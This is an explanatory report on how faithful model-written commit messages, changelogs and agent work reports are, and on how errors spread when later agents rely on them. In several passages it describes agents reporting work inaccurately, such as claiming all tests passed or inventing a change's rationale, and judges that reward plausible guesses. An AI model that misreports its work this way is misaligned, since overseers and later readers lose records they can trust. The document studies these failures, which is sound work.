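# Model-Written Project Records: How Faithful They Are and What Happens When Later Models Rely on Them

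## How models came to write and read project records

Project records document how a piece of software changed and why. Programmers have written them for decades, usually a few lines at a time, for colleagues who would otherwise have to read the code. Language models now write many of them. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out a programming task. It usually also writes the account of what it did, and the next agent on the project may read that account before changing anything.

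### One change and its records

Nearly every software project uses a version control program, which stores each saved state of the project's files so that anyone can compare two states or go back to an earlier one. The most common such program is Git, and GitHub is the largest website for storing and discussing Git projects. Programmers call a project's files and their history a repository.

Take an invented example. Members of a public library pay their fines through a small program. The program asks an outside payment company to charge the member's card, and gives up if no answer comes within five seconds. Members complain that payments fail. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this, and the agent changes one number in one file:

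```diff
  payments.py
- REPLY_TIMEOUT = 5
+ REPLY_TIMEOUT = 30
```

This is a diff, which shows the exact lines that a change removes (marked with a minus) and adds (marked with a plus). To save the change, the agent makes a commit, a stored point in the project's history that carries an author's name and a time. Git also stores a short text with the commit, called the commit message. The agent writes "Raise payment timeout to 30 seconds" and, underneath, "The payment company can take 20 seconds to answer at the end of the month, so members saw failed payments."

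So far the commit exists only in the agent's copy of the project. To get it into the version everyone uses, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to accept one or more commits. Other developers can read the diff, comment and approve on the pull request's page. In the description at the top of the page, the agent repeats the reason for the change and adds that nothing else is affected. A colleague approves, and GitHub merges the commit into the main version. Some weeks later the developers publish version 2.4 of the program with a changelog, which lists the changes since the last version. They compile it from the commits and pull requests, and one line reads, "Fixed: paying a fine no longer fails when the payment company is slow."

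With agents, models also began to write work reports and instruction files. When the agent finishes, it reports to the developer: "I raised the timeout and ran the test suite. All 212 tests passed." The developer then has it add the line "Never set the payment timeout below 30 seconds" to the project's instruction file, a text file with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that a coding agent reads at the start of each session.

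Several kinds of reader depend on these records. A reviewer reads the description to learn what the change is for and then, ideally, reads the diff. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically investigated the description's role in review. When something breaks, a developer looks for the commit that introduced the fault. Git's "blame" command lists, for every line of a file, the commit that last changed it, and that commit's message should explain the line. Someone who takes over the library's program from a colleague starts from the same texts, as does an agent that begins a new session with no memory of the previous one. Years later, an auditor may want to know who changed the handling of card payments, who approved the change, and on what grounds.

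### What the system records and what someone asserts

Git computes the diff from the stored files, and anyone can recompute it to check. Software also generates the commit time, the author field, the list of changed files, GitHub's entry on who approved the pull request, and the test output. The rest is prose written by a person or a model: the commit message, the pull request description, the changelog, the work report, and the line in the instruction file. Git does not compare the commit message with the diff, so if the agent had raised the timeout and written "Correct spelling on help page", Git would have stored both.

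Mechanical records can mislead too, though in narrower ways. Git copies the author's name from a setting on the computer, so an agent that works on a developer's machine may leave the developer's name in the author field. Test output shows that certain tests passed on a certain state of the code, but it doesn't establish that members can pay their fines. The lines that the test program printed are a mechanical record, but the agent's sentence "All 212 tests passed" is an assertion about that record and may not match it.

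The mechanical part of a record almost never contains the reason for a change. The diff shows that 5 became 30, but it doesn't show that the payment company's month-end delays were the reason. Stetsenko argues in *Lore* (2026) that a commit keeps the diff but loses the reasoning behind it. A reader who wants to know why a change was made has only the prose to rely on, and nothing checks it.

### Five terms for judging a record

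A statement in a record is *faithful* if the evidence it describes, including the diff and the tool outputs, supports it. "Raise payment timeout to 30 seconds" is faithful because the diff shows that change.

A *false claim* is a statement that the evidence contradicts. If the test output lists 211 passes and one failure, "All 212 tests passed" is a false claim, and anyone who opens the output can see that.

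An *unsupported claim* goes beyond what the evidence establishes, whether or not it is true. The changelog's claim that payments no longer fail when the payment company is slow is unsupported if nobody tried the new version against the real payment service. The claim may well be correct, but it would be wrong on any day when the company took forty seconds to respond.

An *omission* is something important in the work that the record leaves out. If the same commit also deleted the line that logs each failed payment, and the message mentioned only the timeout, every sentence in the message would be true, but a reviewer who relied on it would miss the more serious change.

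The *rationale*, or the reason for a change, is the hardest part to judge. Here it is the slow answers at the end of the month. If the developer gave the agent a notice from the payment company about these delays, the sentence is faithful. If the agent had no such information and guessed, the sentence is unsupported, even if the guess is right. The diff is the same in both cases, so a checker who has only the diff cannot tell which one occurred.

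### Agents as writers

Nobody knows exactly how many records models write, because many agents leave no visible mark. The broadest attempt at a count is a census by Khosravani and Mockus (2026). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* searched an archive of more than 180 million public repositories for four kinds of trace: accounts that belong to an agent, signature phrases in commit messages, tags that a tool adds to a developer's name, and configuration files. Between December 2025 and April 2026, 315,426 projects received at least one commit that bore an agent's mark. Within those projects, agents' share of commits, excluding older kinds of bot, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. In the archive's December 2024 snapshot, 92,276 projects already had an instruction file for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, but none had Claude configuration files. By April 2026, 21,078 projects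 had a CLAUDE.md file or a folder of Claude settings.

The commit figures are better read as minimums. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the census found 850,157 commits in the October 2025 snapshot, but a search for the agent's own account recovered only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others were identified by a line in the commit message that names Claude as author or co-author, which a developer can delete. Merging can also remove the agent's name. OpenAI's agent Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, yet Khosravani and Mockus found just 843 commits with its signature, because projects commonly squash a pull request's commits into a single new one that doesn't name the agent. The search also flags some commits wrongly, though these must be few compared with the ones it misses. When the two researchers checked 95 commits from the latest snapshot that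 the search had flagged by message signature, 90.5% were right.

Newer projects use agents much more. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, examined 12,794 projects started after late August 2025, all with at least 100 commits and some following on GitHub. They found traces of agents in 71.8% of them, compared with 26.5% of older projects. Among the new projects that keep agent files in the repository, 41.2% had visible AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits. In 34.6% of these projects, the agent files had changed more than twenty times, although the projects were only a few months old.

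Both studies stop in the spring of 2026. In September, more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), an EconoTimes report on GitHub's annual statistics. There were 110 million such pull requests that month, about six times the March number. GitHub attributed the rise to better models, better tools and more agents running on remote servers. Its 17% for March does not contradict the census's 6.7% for the same month, because the census counts only commits with a visible mark in public projects. GitHub counts pull requests, and its totals generally include private projects.

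A person can rewrite an agent's draft of a pull request description before anyone else reads it, but the wording of the descriptions suggests that people mostly leave the drafts alone. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, highlighted an analysis by Louis Abraham that sorts pull request descriptions into eight styles by vocabulary alone. One style, which Gruber believes is Claude's, grew from 1.0% of the collection at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Vocabulary doesn't prove authorship, but such a fast change is hard to explain by human habit.

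### Agents as readers

Agents now also read project history, often because their designers tell them to. In one experiment in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the instructions told the agent to look up a file's past commits before every edit, and to find out when and why each piece of code named in the task was added. These instructions raised the share of tasks that one model, Qwen3.6 27B, solved at the first attempt by 17.13%. Part of the improvement was spurious, because the test repositories still held history from after each task was set, sometimes including the solution. All four models in the experiment scored lower once the researchers removed this later history. The experiment is better evidence that agents can be made to consult the history than that doing so makes them much more capable.

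Some systems draw mainly on the parts of the record that tools generate automatically. *HAFixAgent* (2025) runs Git's blame command on the faulty lines and gives a repair agent material from the commit that last changed them, such as its diff. *Inquest* (2026) looks for past failures that resemble a new one, because the commit that fixed an old failure shows which files were at fault. Since neither system relies mainly on commit messages, a misleading one would do limited harm.

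Others depend on the prose. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the commit that introduced a fault, and the tool it uses to open a commit returns the message and the diff together. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that relies more heavily on the messages. Given a fault report, it has to work out which files need repair. It can search up to 7,000 earlier commits, but the search compares its query only with the commit messages, and the agent can open a diff only after its message has matched. It can also consult summaries, written beforehand by a language model, of the 200 most frequently edited files. On 500 real faults, the agent's five best guesses covered all the files that needed changing in 76.5% of cases, compared with 71.6% without these aids. The model was GPT-4o, which is old by now, and the benefit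 was uneven. In the group of projects with the shortest histories, accuracy fell from 67.4% to 54.3%. A search of this kind would find the timeout commit in the library's program under "payment", but would miss it if the message were about spelling, however informative the diff.

The dependence is clearest when one agent directs others. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system in which a controlling agent assigns programming work and learns what happened only from the summary each worker writes. For a benchmark in which the workers write whole programs, the controller also has a tool that gives it read-only access to the repository, so it can compare the summaries with the committed code.

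Most readers of project records either have only the summary, as that controller did before it got the tool, or read only the summary because it is much quicker than reading the work. Suppose an agent tries next year to make the library's payment page faster. It finds the rule about thirty seconds in the instruction file, and a commit message giving slow answers at the end of the month as the reason. If the first agent guessed that reason, the rule has no basis, but the new agent will probably obey it anyway. How often is the prose in such records wrong, and what happens when later work relies on a wrong sentence?

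## Scoring generated commit messages against human-written ones

Researchers have studied machine-written commit messages for longer than most other machine-written project records, but for most of that time they did not check whether the messages were true. In the usual experiment, a program writes a message for a diff from a public project, and researchers measure how closely it resembles the developer's original message. They call the original the reference message and treat it as the right answer.

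### Translating diffs into English

In *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017) treated the task as translating a diff into a message. They began with about two million commits from 1,000 popular Java projects on GitHub. They kept only the first sentence of each message, dropped diffs longer than 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and then dropped messages that didn't open with a verb and its object, as in "add support". They trained a neural network on 26,000 of the remaining 32,000 commits and tested it on 3,000. It scored 31.92 out of 100 on a measure called BLEU, while an older translation program scored 3.63.

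BLEU comes from machine translation. Its building block is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP) that lowers the score of a text shorter than its reference:

```
BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1              if c > r
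BP = e^(1 − r/c)    otherwise

c = length of the generated text, r = length of the reference
```

Suppose the developer wrote "add null check in parser" and the program wrote "remove null check in parser". Four of the program's five words match, as do three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two quadruples. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1. The product of the four shares is 0.2, and its fourth root is about 0.67. That is a very high score in this field, but the message reports the opposite of what happened. "Guard against missing values when parsing" describes the change correctly, since a null is a programmer's marker for a missing value, but it shares no word with the reference and scores 0. BLEU is unreliable for single sentences, so Jiang and colleagues added up the counts over the whole test set. This evens out accidents of wording, but the score still doesn't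 measure whether the messages are true.

They also had 20 people, 18 of them professional programmers, rate how similar each generated message was to its reference message, from 0 (no similarity) to 7 (identical in meaning). Of 983 generated messages, 248 got a 0 and 234 got a 7, so the scores tended toward the two extremes. These raters would have caught the swap of "add" and "remove". But they never saw the diff, so a generated message that repeated an error in the developer's message would still get a 7.

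### Repairing the formula

By 2021 several groups had built competing systems, but their published scores weren't comparable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models*, found three versions of BLEU in use. The versions differ in how they treat capital letters and in smoothing, a correction that keeps a short message from scoring 0 just because it has no matching run of four words. For the reference "Fix merge conflicts" and the generated message "fix merge conflicts", the three versions give scores of 100, 25 and 0. The choice of version could decide which system won. On the 2017 dataset, a newer system, PtrGNCMsg, beat Jiang and colleagues' model by 35.41 to 34.03 under one version and lost by 29.86 to 31.11 under another.

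To choose between the versions, Tao and colleagues picked 100 message pairs on which the versions disagreed strongly and had three experienced programmers rate how similar each pair was in meaning. They computed the rank correlation between each version's scores and the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best version reached 0.62 and the worst 0.20. *Evaluating Commit Message Generation* (Dey, Vinayakarao and colleagues, 2022) reused these ratings to test other formulas. METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, reached 0.75. The paper's own variant, Log-MNEXT, reached 0.83, largely because it ignores punctuation. A hundred pairs is a small sample, and the two studies drew opposite conclusions from it about whether smoothing helps.

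A higher correlation here means only that a formula better predicts how similar two messages look to a person. METEOR's standard formula gives the reversed parser message a score of about 0.79, higher than BLEU's. Four of the five words match in one unbroken run, so the penalty for scrambled word order is tiny.

The human standard had the same gap. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, a developer had repaired a method named setIndices in a graphics library, and a system wrote "[fixed] Mesh.setVertices()". Tao and colleagues call this message "relatively reasonable" and object that one version of BLEU gives it 0. The message does deserve some credit for resembling the reference, but it falsely records a change to a different method, and someone who later searched the history for changes to setVertices would find the wrong commit.

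### What the reference messages lack

All these measures depend on the developer's message being good. In 2018 Liu and colleagues checked the 2017 dataset and, according to Tao and colleagues, found that about 16% of its messages were noise. Some were written by bots, and others were written by people but contained almost no information about the change. Formulaic messages are easy to reproduce, so the noise inflated the scores. When Tao and colleagues split the test set, Jiang and colleagues' model scored 94.43 on the noisy messages and 19.09 on the rest.

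Liu and colleagues also built NNGen, which finds the most similar diff in its collection and copies that diff's message. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, it outscored the neural networks on the 2017 dataset under all three versions of BLEU, both before and after the noise was removed. Repetition explains part of this, since 29% of the test messages in the original dataset also appeared in the training data. A copied message may also give a reason that applied to a different change.

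Dyer and colleagues examined 23,000 Java projects on SourceForge, an older hosting site, and found that about 14% of the commit messages were empty. Most later work uses a criterion from Tian and colleagues (2022), that a good message describes what changed and why. They concluded that nearly 44% of the messages in very active open-source projects needed significant improvement, as Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*.

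The reason for a change is the part most often missing from human-written commit messages. *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 63,533 commits from projects that follow a common format for commit messages, and about 67% gave no explicit reason. When generated messages are scored against references like these, explaining the change does little to raise the score. A program trained on such messages would also have had few explanations to learn from.

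The mismatch between automatic scores and human judgment became clearer with general-purpose language models. *Using Large Language Models for Commit Message Generation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared eight candidate messages for each of 366 diffs: three from language models (ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2), four from older systems, and the developer's own. Two of the authors, who couldn't see where each message came from, each picked the one that best fitted the diff. They chose a language model's message in 78% of cases and the developer's in 13.1%. They chose the larger Llama 2 most often, although it had scored below all five older systems in the comparison on the version of BLEU that Tao and colleagues recommend.

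In one of the 366 cases, a developer assigned the value "default" to a name setting and described the change as "Fixing mongo storage provider name." Both raters preferred ChatGPT's message, "Set default value for name in MongoDBStorageProvider", which scored 16.51 on BLEU. NNGen's message, "Initialize ExternalComponent with empty strings", scored higher, at 19.30, although it describes an unrelated change.

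The 78% overstates the models' advantage, because three language models were competing with one developer. The two larger models each won about 32% of the cases, and the small Llama 2 won about 13%, the same as the developers. The raters also judged how well each message fit the diff, so a developer who gave a reason from outside the diff would probably get little credit for it. The two larger models are long out of date, and the result matters now mainly as early evidence that a message can fit a diff well and still look nothing like the reference.

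Other human evaluations still used the developer's message as the standard. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) defined a generated message's accuracy as its equivalence in meaning to the developer's. It also asked evaluators a more practical question, whether they would use the message if they had written the code themselves.

### Scoring without a reference

More recent work has a language model grade the message without comparing it to a human-written one. Zeng and colleagues tested such judges on 400 commits, half in Python and half in Java, for which developers had rated how well each message covers "what" and "why". The judges came close to human performance when the prompt included a few graded examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and they agreed with people much better than BLEU and similar metrics did. However, Zeng and colleagues deleted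 issue numbers and links when preparing the messages. An issue is a bug report or request filed with a project, and it often contains the reason for a change, so the deletion removed the only part of the message that would have let a reader check that reason.

Wan and colleagues replaced ratings with five yes-or-no questions:

- Rationality: does the message contain a reason?
- Comprehensiveness: does it say what changed, and does it cover every affected file?
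- Non-redundancy: is it free of repetition and filler?
- Authenticity: is it free of changes that are absent from the code?
- Logicality: does it make sense?

The judge, DeepSeek-V3, reads the diff and any related issues, pull requests and comments. On 300 messages, its answers matched the consensus of three developers with a Cohen's kappa of 0.849, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The developers agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.817.

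Wan and colleagues then had six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write messages for 1,000 commits. According to the judge, between 92.0% and 96.6% of each model's messages contained a reason, compared with 33.7% of human messages, and between 98.5% and 100% were free of invented changes, compared with 49.6% of human messages.

That comparison is weak. The human messages were a random sample of the whole collection, while the models worked on commits that Wan and colleagues picked because the original messages gave both "what" and "why". The 49.6% is also hard to believe, because it would mean that half of all developers' messages mention changes the developers never made. On the authenticity question, the judge agreed with people 90.3% of the time, so the gap between 98.5% and 100% is little evidence of which model is more truthful, and neither number can replace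 a hand count of invented content. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was also one of the six models tested, but it scored lowest of the six for giving reasons, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself.

Scores also depend on which model does the judging, and some studies change the judge between measurements. Haque, Patel and Raychura (2026), in *CommitLLM*, trained a small model to write commit messages and gave 50 of them scores out of 5. Training raised the average from 1.97 to 2.20. A hard length limit and a routine that strips chatty filler then raised it to 3.68, with no further training. But before grading the final set, they ran out of free quota on their 70-billion-parameter judge and switched to an 8-billion-parameter one, so the scores don't show how much of the last increase came from the tidier text.

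*ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison between BLEU and a judge. The study compared a model trained jointly on four programming tasks with a specialist trained only on commit messages. Both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and were tested on 500 diffs. GPT-4 scored the messages from 0 to 4 by Zeng and colleagues' two criteria. ROUGE-L in the table is another overlap measure, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

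| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Judge (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.8 | 15.5 | 12.9 | 1.62 |
| Commit message specialist | 41.2 | 21.4 | 17.3 | 2.88 |
| ASTOR | 35.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 | 3.08 |

The specialist scores clearly higher on BLEU, but ASTOR scores higher with the judge. The other two overlap measures rank the models in the same order as the judge, and ASTOR also led on BLEU when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different base model. Overlap with human messages has some value as a training signal too. The specialist's training reward combined a check of the output format with the average of the three overlap scores, and that training raised its judge score from 1.62 to 2.88. The results therefore show only that BLEU can put two good systems in the wrong order, and only if the judge was right. Chen and colleagues relied on Zeng and colleagues' earlier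 validation for that assumption.

### Taking the reason from an issue

Showing a model more code does little to help it explain why a change was made. Wan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write two messages for each of 200 commits, one with extra information about the functions and classes around the change and one without. Human evaluators judged that the messages written with the extra information described what changed better in 34 cases and worse in 10. On the reason for the change, they rated the two messages as tied in 189 cases.

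Issues are a more promising source. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a commit from the Apache Isis project. A model correctly wrote that the commit updated the Javassist library from version 3.18.1 to 3.19.0, which was close in meaning to the developer's "Bumping version of javassist to latest." Neither message mentions what a maintainer would most want to know, which is that the commit fixed an issue reporting that the program was running out of memory. When a search tool tried to find the commit that fixed this issue, working from the generated message, it ranked the right one 249th.

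Their system, TraceMsg, works in stages:

1. A model reads each diff on its own and writes what changed, plus a guess at why.
2. Given an issue, the system searches these messages for commits that may have fixed it, and a model narrows the results to ten.
3. A model compares the issue with each of the ten commits, using patterns from past issues and their fixes.
4. The system rewrites the "why" of each candidate in light of that issue and ranks the ten again.

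On 2,503 issues from six Apache projects, the right commit ranked first 69.7% of the time before the rewriting and 89.3% after it. Even the first guess at the "why" was useful, because without any "why" the earlier ranking put the right commit first only 51.1% of the time.

Access to the right issue improves the messages by supplying information that the diff lacks. In a project that reads data from Kafka, a streaming system, one commit added a parameter for extracting keys. A system without access to the issue described the parameter accurately but gave no reason for adding it. TraceMsg explained that Kafka keys can be null, that this made streaming fail, and that the parameter lets the program derive a key from the data instead. All of this was in the issue or followed from it.

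TraceMsg rewrites the reason for all ten candidate commits, though usually only one of them fixed the issue. Zhou and colleagues say that the same commit may get different reasons for different issues, and they use the rewritten reasons to rank commits, not to replace the original messages. This is harmless in a search tool, but in a project's permanent history, a fluent account of a problem the commit never addressed would be worse than no reason at all.

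Zhou and colleagues also had a judge with access to the issue rate the messages for the true issue–commit pairs. TraceMsg scored 3.85 out of 5 for how well its messages explained the cause, and two other systems scored 3.13 and 1.93. Human raters gave similar marks on a sample of 120 pairs. Of the three systems, only TraceMsg had read the issue that the graders were checking against, so the result mostly shows that having the issue helps.

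### What a judge can verify about a reason

According to its message, the library's timeout commit was made because the payment company answers slowly at the end of the month. A judge that has the diff and the message can confirm that the new limit is 30 seconds. It can also reject "Shorten the payment timeout", or a reason that the code contradicts, such as "so that members see an error sooner". But it can't confirm the month-end delays from the diff, so a high mark for the "why" means only that the reason is plausible.

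Good agreement with human raters doesn't solve this. Raters who see only the diff and the message lack the same information the judge lacks, so they can agree with it perfectly even when the stated reason is invented. CommitSuite's judge may also see related issues, but its rationality question covers only whether a reason is present, so an invented one counts.

A judge that also has the right issue can check whether it reports slow answers at the end of the month, which would give the sentence a source. The check still depends on the issue being correctly linked to the commit and on whoever filed it having understood the problem. Zhou and colleagues removed issues with unclear links or very thin descriptions from their test, but ordinary projects have many such issues. Often there is no issue because the developer told the agent the reason in conversation, and the judge would then need that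 conversation.

Until judges have such evidence, their scores reward guessing. An agent with no information about why a change was necessary can pass CommitSuite's first question by inventing a reason, but fails if it gives none. Chen and colleagues reserve their judge's top mark for messages that convey both "what" and "why" accurately and completely, though the judge is given only the diff and the message. Their prompt tells the model to infer the "likely purpose or motivation" from the diff alone. They also suggest that a model judge could replace text overlap as the training reward. If that judge were given only the diff, training would favour a plausible guess over leaving out an unknown reason.

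## Benchmarks for generated release notes and changelogs

Unlike a commit message, which describes one change and is usually written with the diff at hand, a changelog often covers dozens of commits and may be compiled by a program that never reads a diff. Researchers mostly call changelogs release notes and have studied them with much the same methods as commit messages.

### How a program compiles a changelog

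A typical system selects the commits worth mentioning, sorts them into groups such as new features and bug fixes, ranks them by importance, and rewrites them for readers, with each step introducing different errors.

Selecting which changes to report mainly causes omissions. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (Bhati, 2026) describes a system that emails engineers a report whenever a batch of changes moves a stage closer to release. Before the language model gets any input, a filter removes commits whose messages start with labels such as "docs:" or "chore:", or contain words such as "bump" or "revert". The filter typically discards 40–60% of commits, and a serious change that someone labelled "chore:" would be among them. The filter can also cause false claims. If one commit adds a feature and a later "revert" commit removes it, the filter keeps the first and drops the second, so the report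 announces a feature that the software doesn't have.

Sorting errors put a change under the wrong heading, which matters most when the change breaks programs that rely on the old behaviour. Models have few examples of such changes to learn from. *RNSum* (Kamezawa, Nishida and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early system that classifies each commit message and then summarises each class. In its collection of about 82,000 release notes, deprecations, removals and breaking changes together made up 4.2% of the classified material, compared with 60.0% for bug fixes.

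Ranking determines which changes appear first and, if there is a cutoff, which are left out. Few readers want every commit listed, so it is often hard to say which omissions are errors.

Unsupported claims get in during rewriting. Bhati's system prompts the model to describe the "business impact" of the changes, but gives it only the commit messages and statistics such as the number of changed lines. In Bhati's example, a commit labelled as a fix to a "repository publication timeout" became a "reliability fix" in the summary. The model had no evidence about reliability beyond the message, though its description may well be right.

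### ReleaseEval

Meng, Ren and Visser (2025) collected 94,987 release notes for *ReleaseEval* from 3,369 GitHub repositories in six programming languages, along with more than a million commits behind them. They removed notes that were empty, very short or very long, or that covered fewer than two kinds of change. Three experienced programmers rated 1,000 of the remaining notes from 1 to 5. Organisation got the highest average, 4.74, and completeness the lowest, 3.85, so even the human-written references leave things out.

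The benchmark has three tasks, which differ only in what the model gets to read:

- In *commit2sum*, it reads the commit messages between two versions.
- In *tree2sum*, it reads the messages arranged as a tree, which shows where developers split off from the main version and where they merged back.
- In *diff2sum*, it reads the changed lines of code and the names of the files.

Meng and colleagues trained five models on about 76,000 of the notes and scored the models' outputs by their overlap with the human-written notes, using BLEU and two similar measures. The table shows the results for Ministral-8B, which had the highest scores on *tree2sum*. The last four columns show the average ratings, from 1 to 5, that three experts gave to 100 randomly chosen outputs of this model.

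| Input | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 37.42 | 49.74 | 51.92 | 3.83 | 3.59 | 3.45 | 4.23 |
| Commit tree | 42.77 | 53.14 | 55.79 | 4.02 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 4.23 |
| Diffs | 32.79 | 43.57 | 44.82 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 4.18 |

Llama 3.1-8B scored slightly higher with commit messages (37.79 BLEU) and with diffs (33.91). Qwen2.5-7B's score fell the most when the input switched to code, from 41.19 with the tree to 19.00 with diffs.

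Diffs are harder partly because they are longer. The average diff in the collection has 1,348 tokens and the average commit message has 14, so the diffs for a whole release can exceed what a model accepts as input. A model that works from diffs also has to figure out which changed lines matter to a user, and the writer of a commit message has already done much of that work. The experts found the notes made from diffs repetitive, which lowered their clarity and conciseness much more than their completeness. None of the models is newer than 2024, and current models accept far longer inputs, so length is probably less of an obstacle now.

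How a system presents code to the model also matters. *VerLog* (Guo, Yang and Cai, 2025) describes a system for Android apps that groups changed functions by which ones call each other, and adds commit messages, a description of the app and worked examples. On 248 releases of 42 apps, 71% of the entries it wrote matched an entry in a reference note, compared with 25% when the same model, GPT-4o-mini, received only the raw diffs.

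The references also give an advantage to models that see commit messages. Meng and colleagues suspect that many smaller projects paste their commit messages into their release notes, which would let a model score well by copying the messages. The results without training fit this explanation, since the messages gave at least the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, almost no advantage before it had seen how maintainers write their notes. It scored 3.43 on BLEU from commit messages, 3.35 from the tree and 3.38 from diffs.

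### How a false commit message becomes a false changelog entry

In two of the three ReleaseEval tasks, the model never sees the code, so it has to take the commit messages as true. If maintainers compiled the reference note from the same messages, any mistakes in the messages will also be in the reference. A model that repeats a false message will then score higher than one that reads the diff and describes the change correctly, so a high score on these tasks isn't evidence that the commit messages were right.

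A high score doesn't rule out errors that the model added. Meng and colleagues print a release note that Ministral-8B wrote from a commit tree. It scored 66.28 on BLEU, far above the average, and they say it captured nearly all the critical changes. But it credits all six changes it shares with the reference to the wrong people, and it gives the version numbers as 8.7.1 to 8.7.2 instead of 8.14.3 to 8.14.4. The model had probably learned from the release notes in its training data that such details belong there, and filled them in without having the information. Git stores each commit's author, so a simple program could have supplied the correct names.

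An invented example shows what an inherited error can cost. Suppose that the public library's program sends its card charges through a small open-source package, which has always tried each charge once. A coding agent working on the package makes this change:

```diff
  charge.py
- MAX_ATTEMPTS = 1
+ MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3
```

The agent writes the commit message "fix: correct attempt count in charge log". This is false, because the change affects the charges, not the log. When the maintainers publish the next version, their changelog tool repeats the error without adding one of its own. It keeps the commit because of the "fix:" label, files it under bug fixes, and rewrites it as "The charge log now shows the right number of attempts."

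The library's developer reads the changelog to decide whether the new version is safe to install. Nothing in it seems to affect payments, so the developer installs the new version without testing them. At the end of the month, when the payment company is slow to answer, the package resends some charges and several members pay the same fine twice.

### SmartNote

A system that reads the code along with the messages has a chance of noticing that a message is false. Daneshyan, He and colleagues (2025), in *SmartNote*, built one around GPT-4o. It works in five stages:

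1. The information retriever collects the commits, diffs and pull requests between two versions, plus data about the project.
2. The settings generator chooses a writing style and other options to suit the kind of project.
3. The commit analyser sorts commits by type and scores their importance, using two small classifiers trained on the history of other projects.
4. The change summariser has GPT-4o write an entry for each commit or pull request, based on its text and its diff.
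5. The composer merges related entries, drops those below an importance cutoff, and reorders and rewrites the rest.

The third stage, a classifier that sorts commits by type, makes many mistakes. It was right 71% of the time in development, about 60% on most projects in the final evaluation, and only about 30% where changes were simple and commit messages were poor. The cutoff in the last stage can also remove too much. For the project Jan, SmartNote's release note had 2 entries and a simpler tool's had 16, and raters preferred the simpler tool's.

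SmartNote could still pass on the false message about the charge log. One of its writing styles uses the original commit messages as entries if GPT-4o judges the project's messages to be good. GPT-4o bases this judgment on published criteria for what a good message contains and doesn't check the messages against the diffs. In the other styles, GPT-4o has both the message and the diff, but Daneshyan and colleagues didn't test what it writes when the two conflict.

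The evaluation used notes generated for the latest releases of 23 open-source projects. Seventeen people, mostly developers and researchers, rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced them. The comparison included the maintainers' own notes and notes from two other tools. DeepRelease is an older neural network that summarises pull requests. Conventional Changelog is a rule-based tool that builds its lists from the labels in commit messages and has more than a million downloads a week.

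| | SmartNote | Maintainers' notes | DeepRelease | Conventional Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 3.71 | 3.39 | 2.74 |
| Clarity | 4.06 | 3.81 | 2.97 | 2.71 |
| Conciseness | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.03 | 2.52 |
| Organisation | 4.10 | 3.52 | 3.42 | 2.61 |
| Share of commits mentioned | 81% | 31% | 41% | 13% |

None of these rows measures accuracy alone. The clarity rating combines accuracy with ease of understanding, so a well-written false entry could still score well. The last row counts a commit as covered if the note mentions it, even if the description is wrong.

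Daneshyan and colleagues report that Conventional Changelog failed on about 54% of the projects, meaning its note was empty or completely wrong. The exact figure is uncertain, because their results table lists 15 successes among the 23 projects, which would make the failure rate 35%. The tool failed mainly because it needs commit messages in a fixed format, which about 90% of the projects they sampled don't enforce. SmartNote succeeded on all 23 projects by the same standard, but a note with a few false entries among many true ones would also count as a success, and those errors are harder to notice than an empty changelog.

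### The missing error rate

No study appears to have measured how often entries in published, model-written changelogs are false. Bhati did not measure the accuracy of the production system's reports, explaining that this would require a set of hand-checked examples that doesn't exist. Results from different systems are also hard to combine, since researchers often evaluate their tools by hand and against different baselines (Bretting, 2026, *Automatic Summary of Code Contributions*).

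Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring faithfulness. They wrote the reference notes themselves after studying the code changes and commit messages, then judged entry by entry whether each generated note matched. VerLog's notes contained 80% of the reference entries, and 71% of its own entries had a match. GPT-4o, given the same information about each release but a plain prompt, scored 67% and 60%. The 29% of VerLog's entries without a match aren't necessarily all errors, since some may describe real changes that the reference notes left out as unimportant. The generated notes were also experimental, and no maintainer had reviewed or published them.

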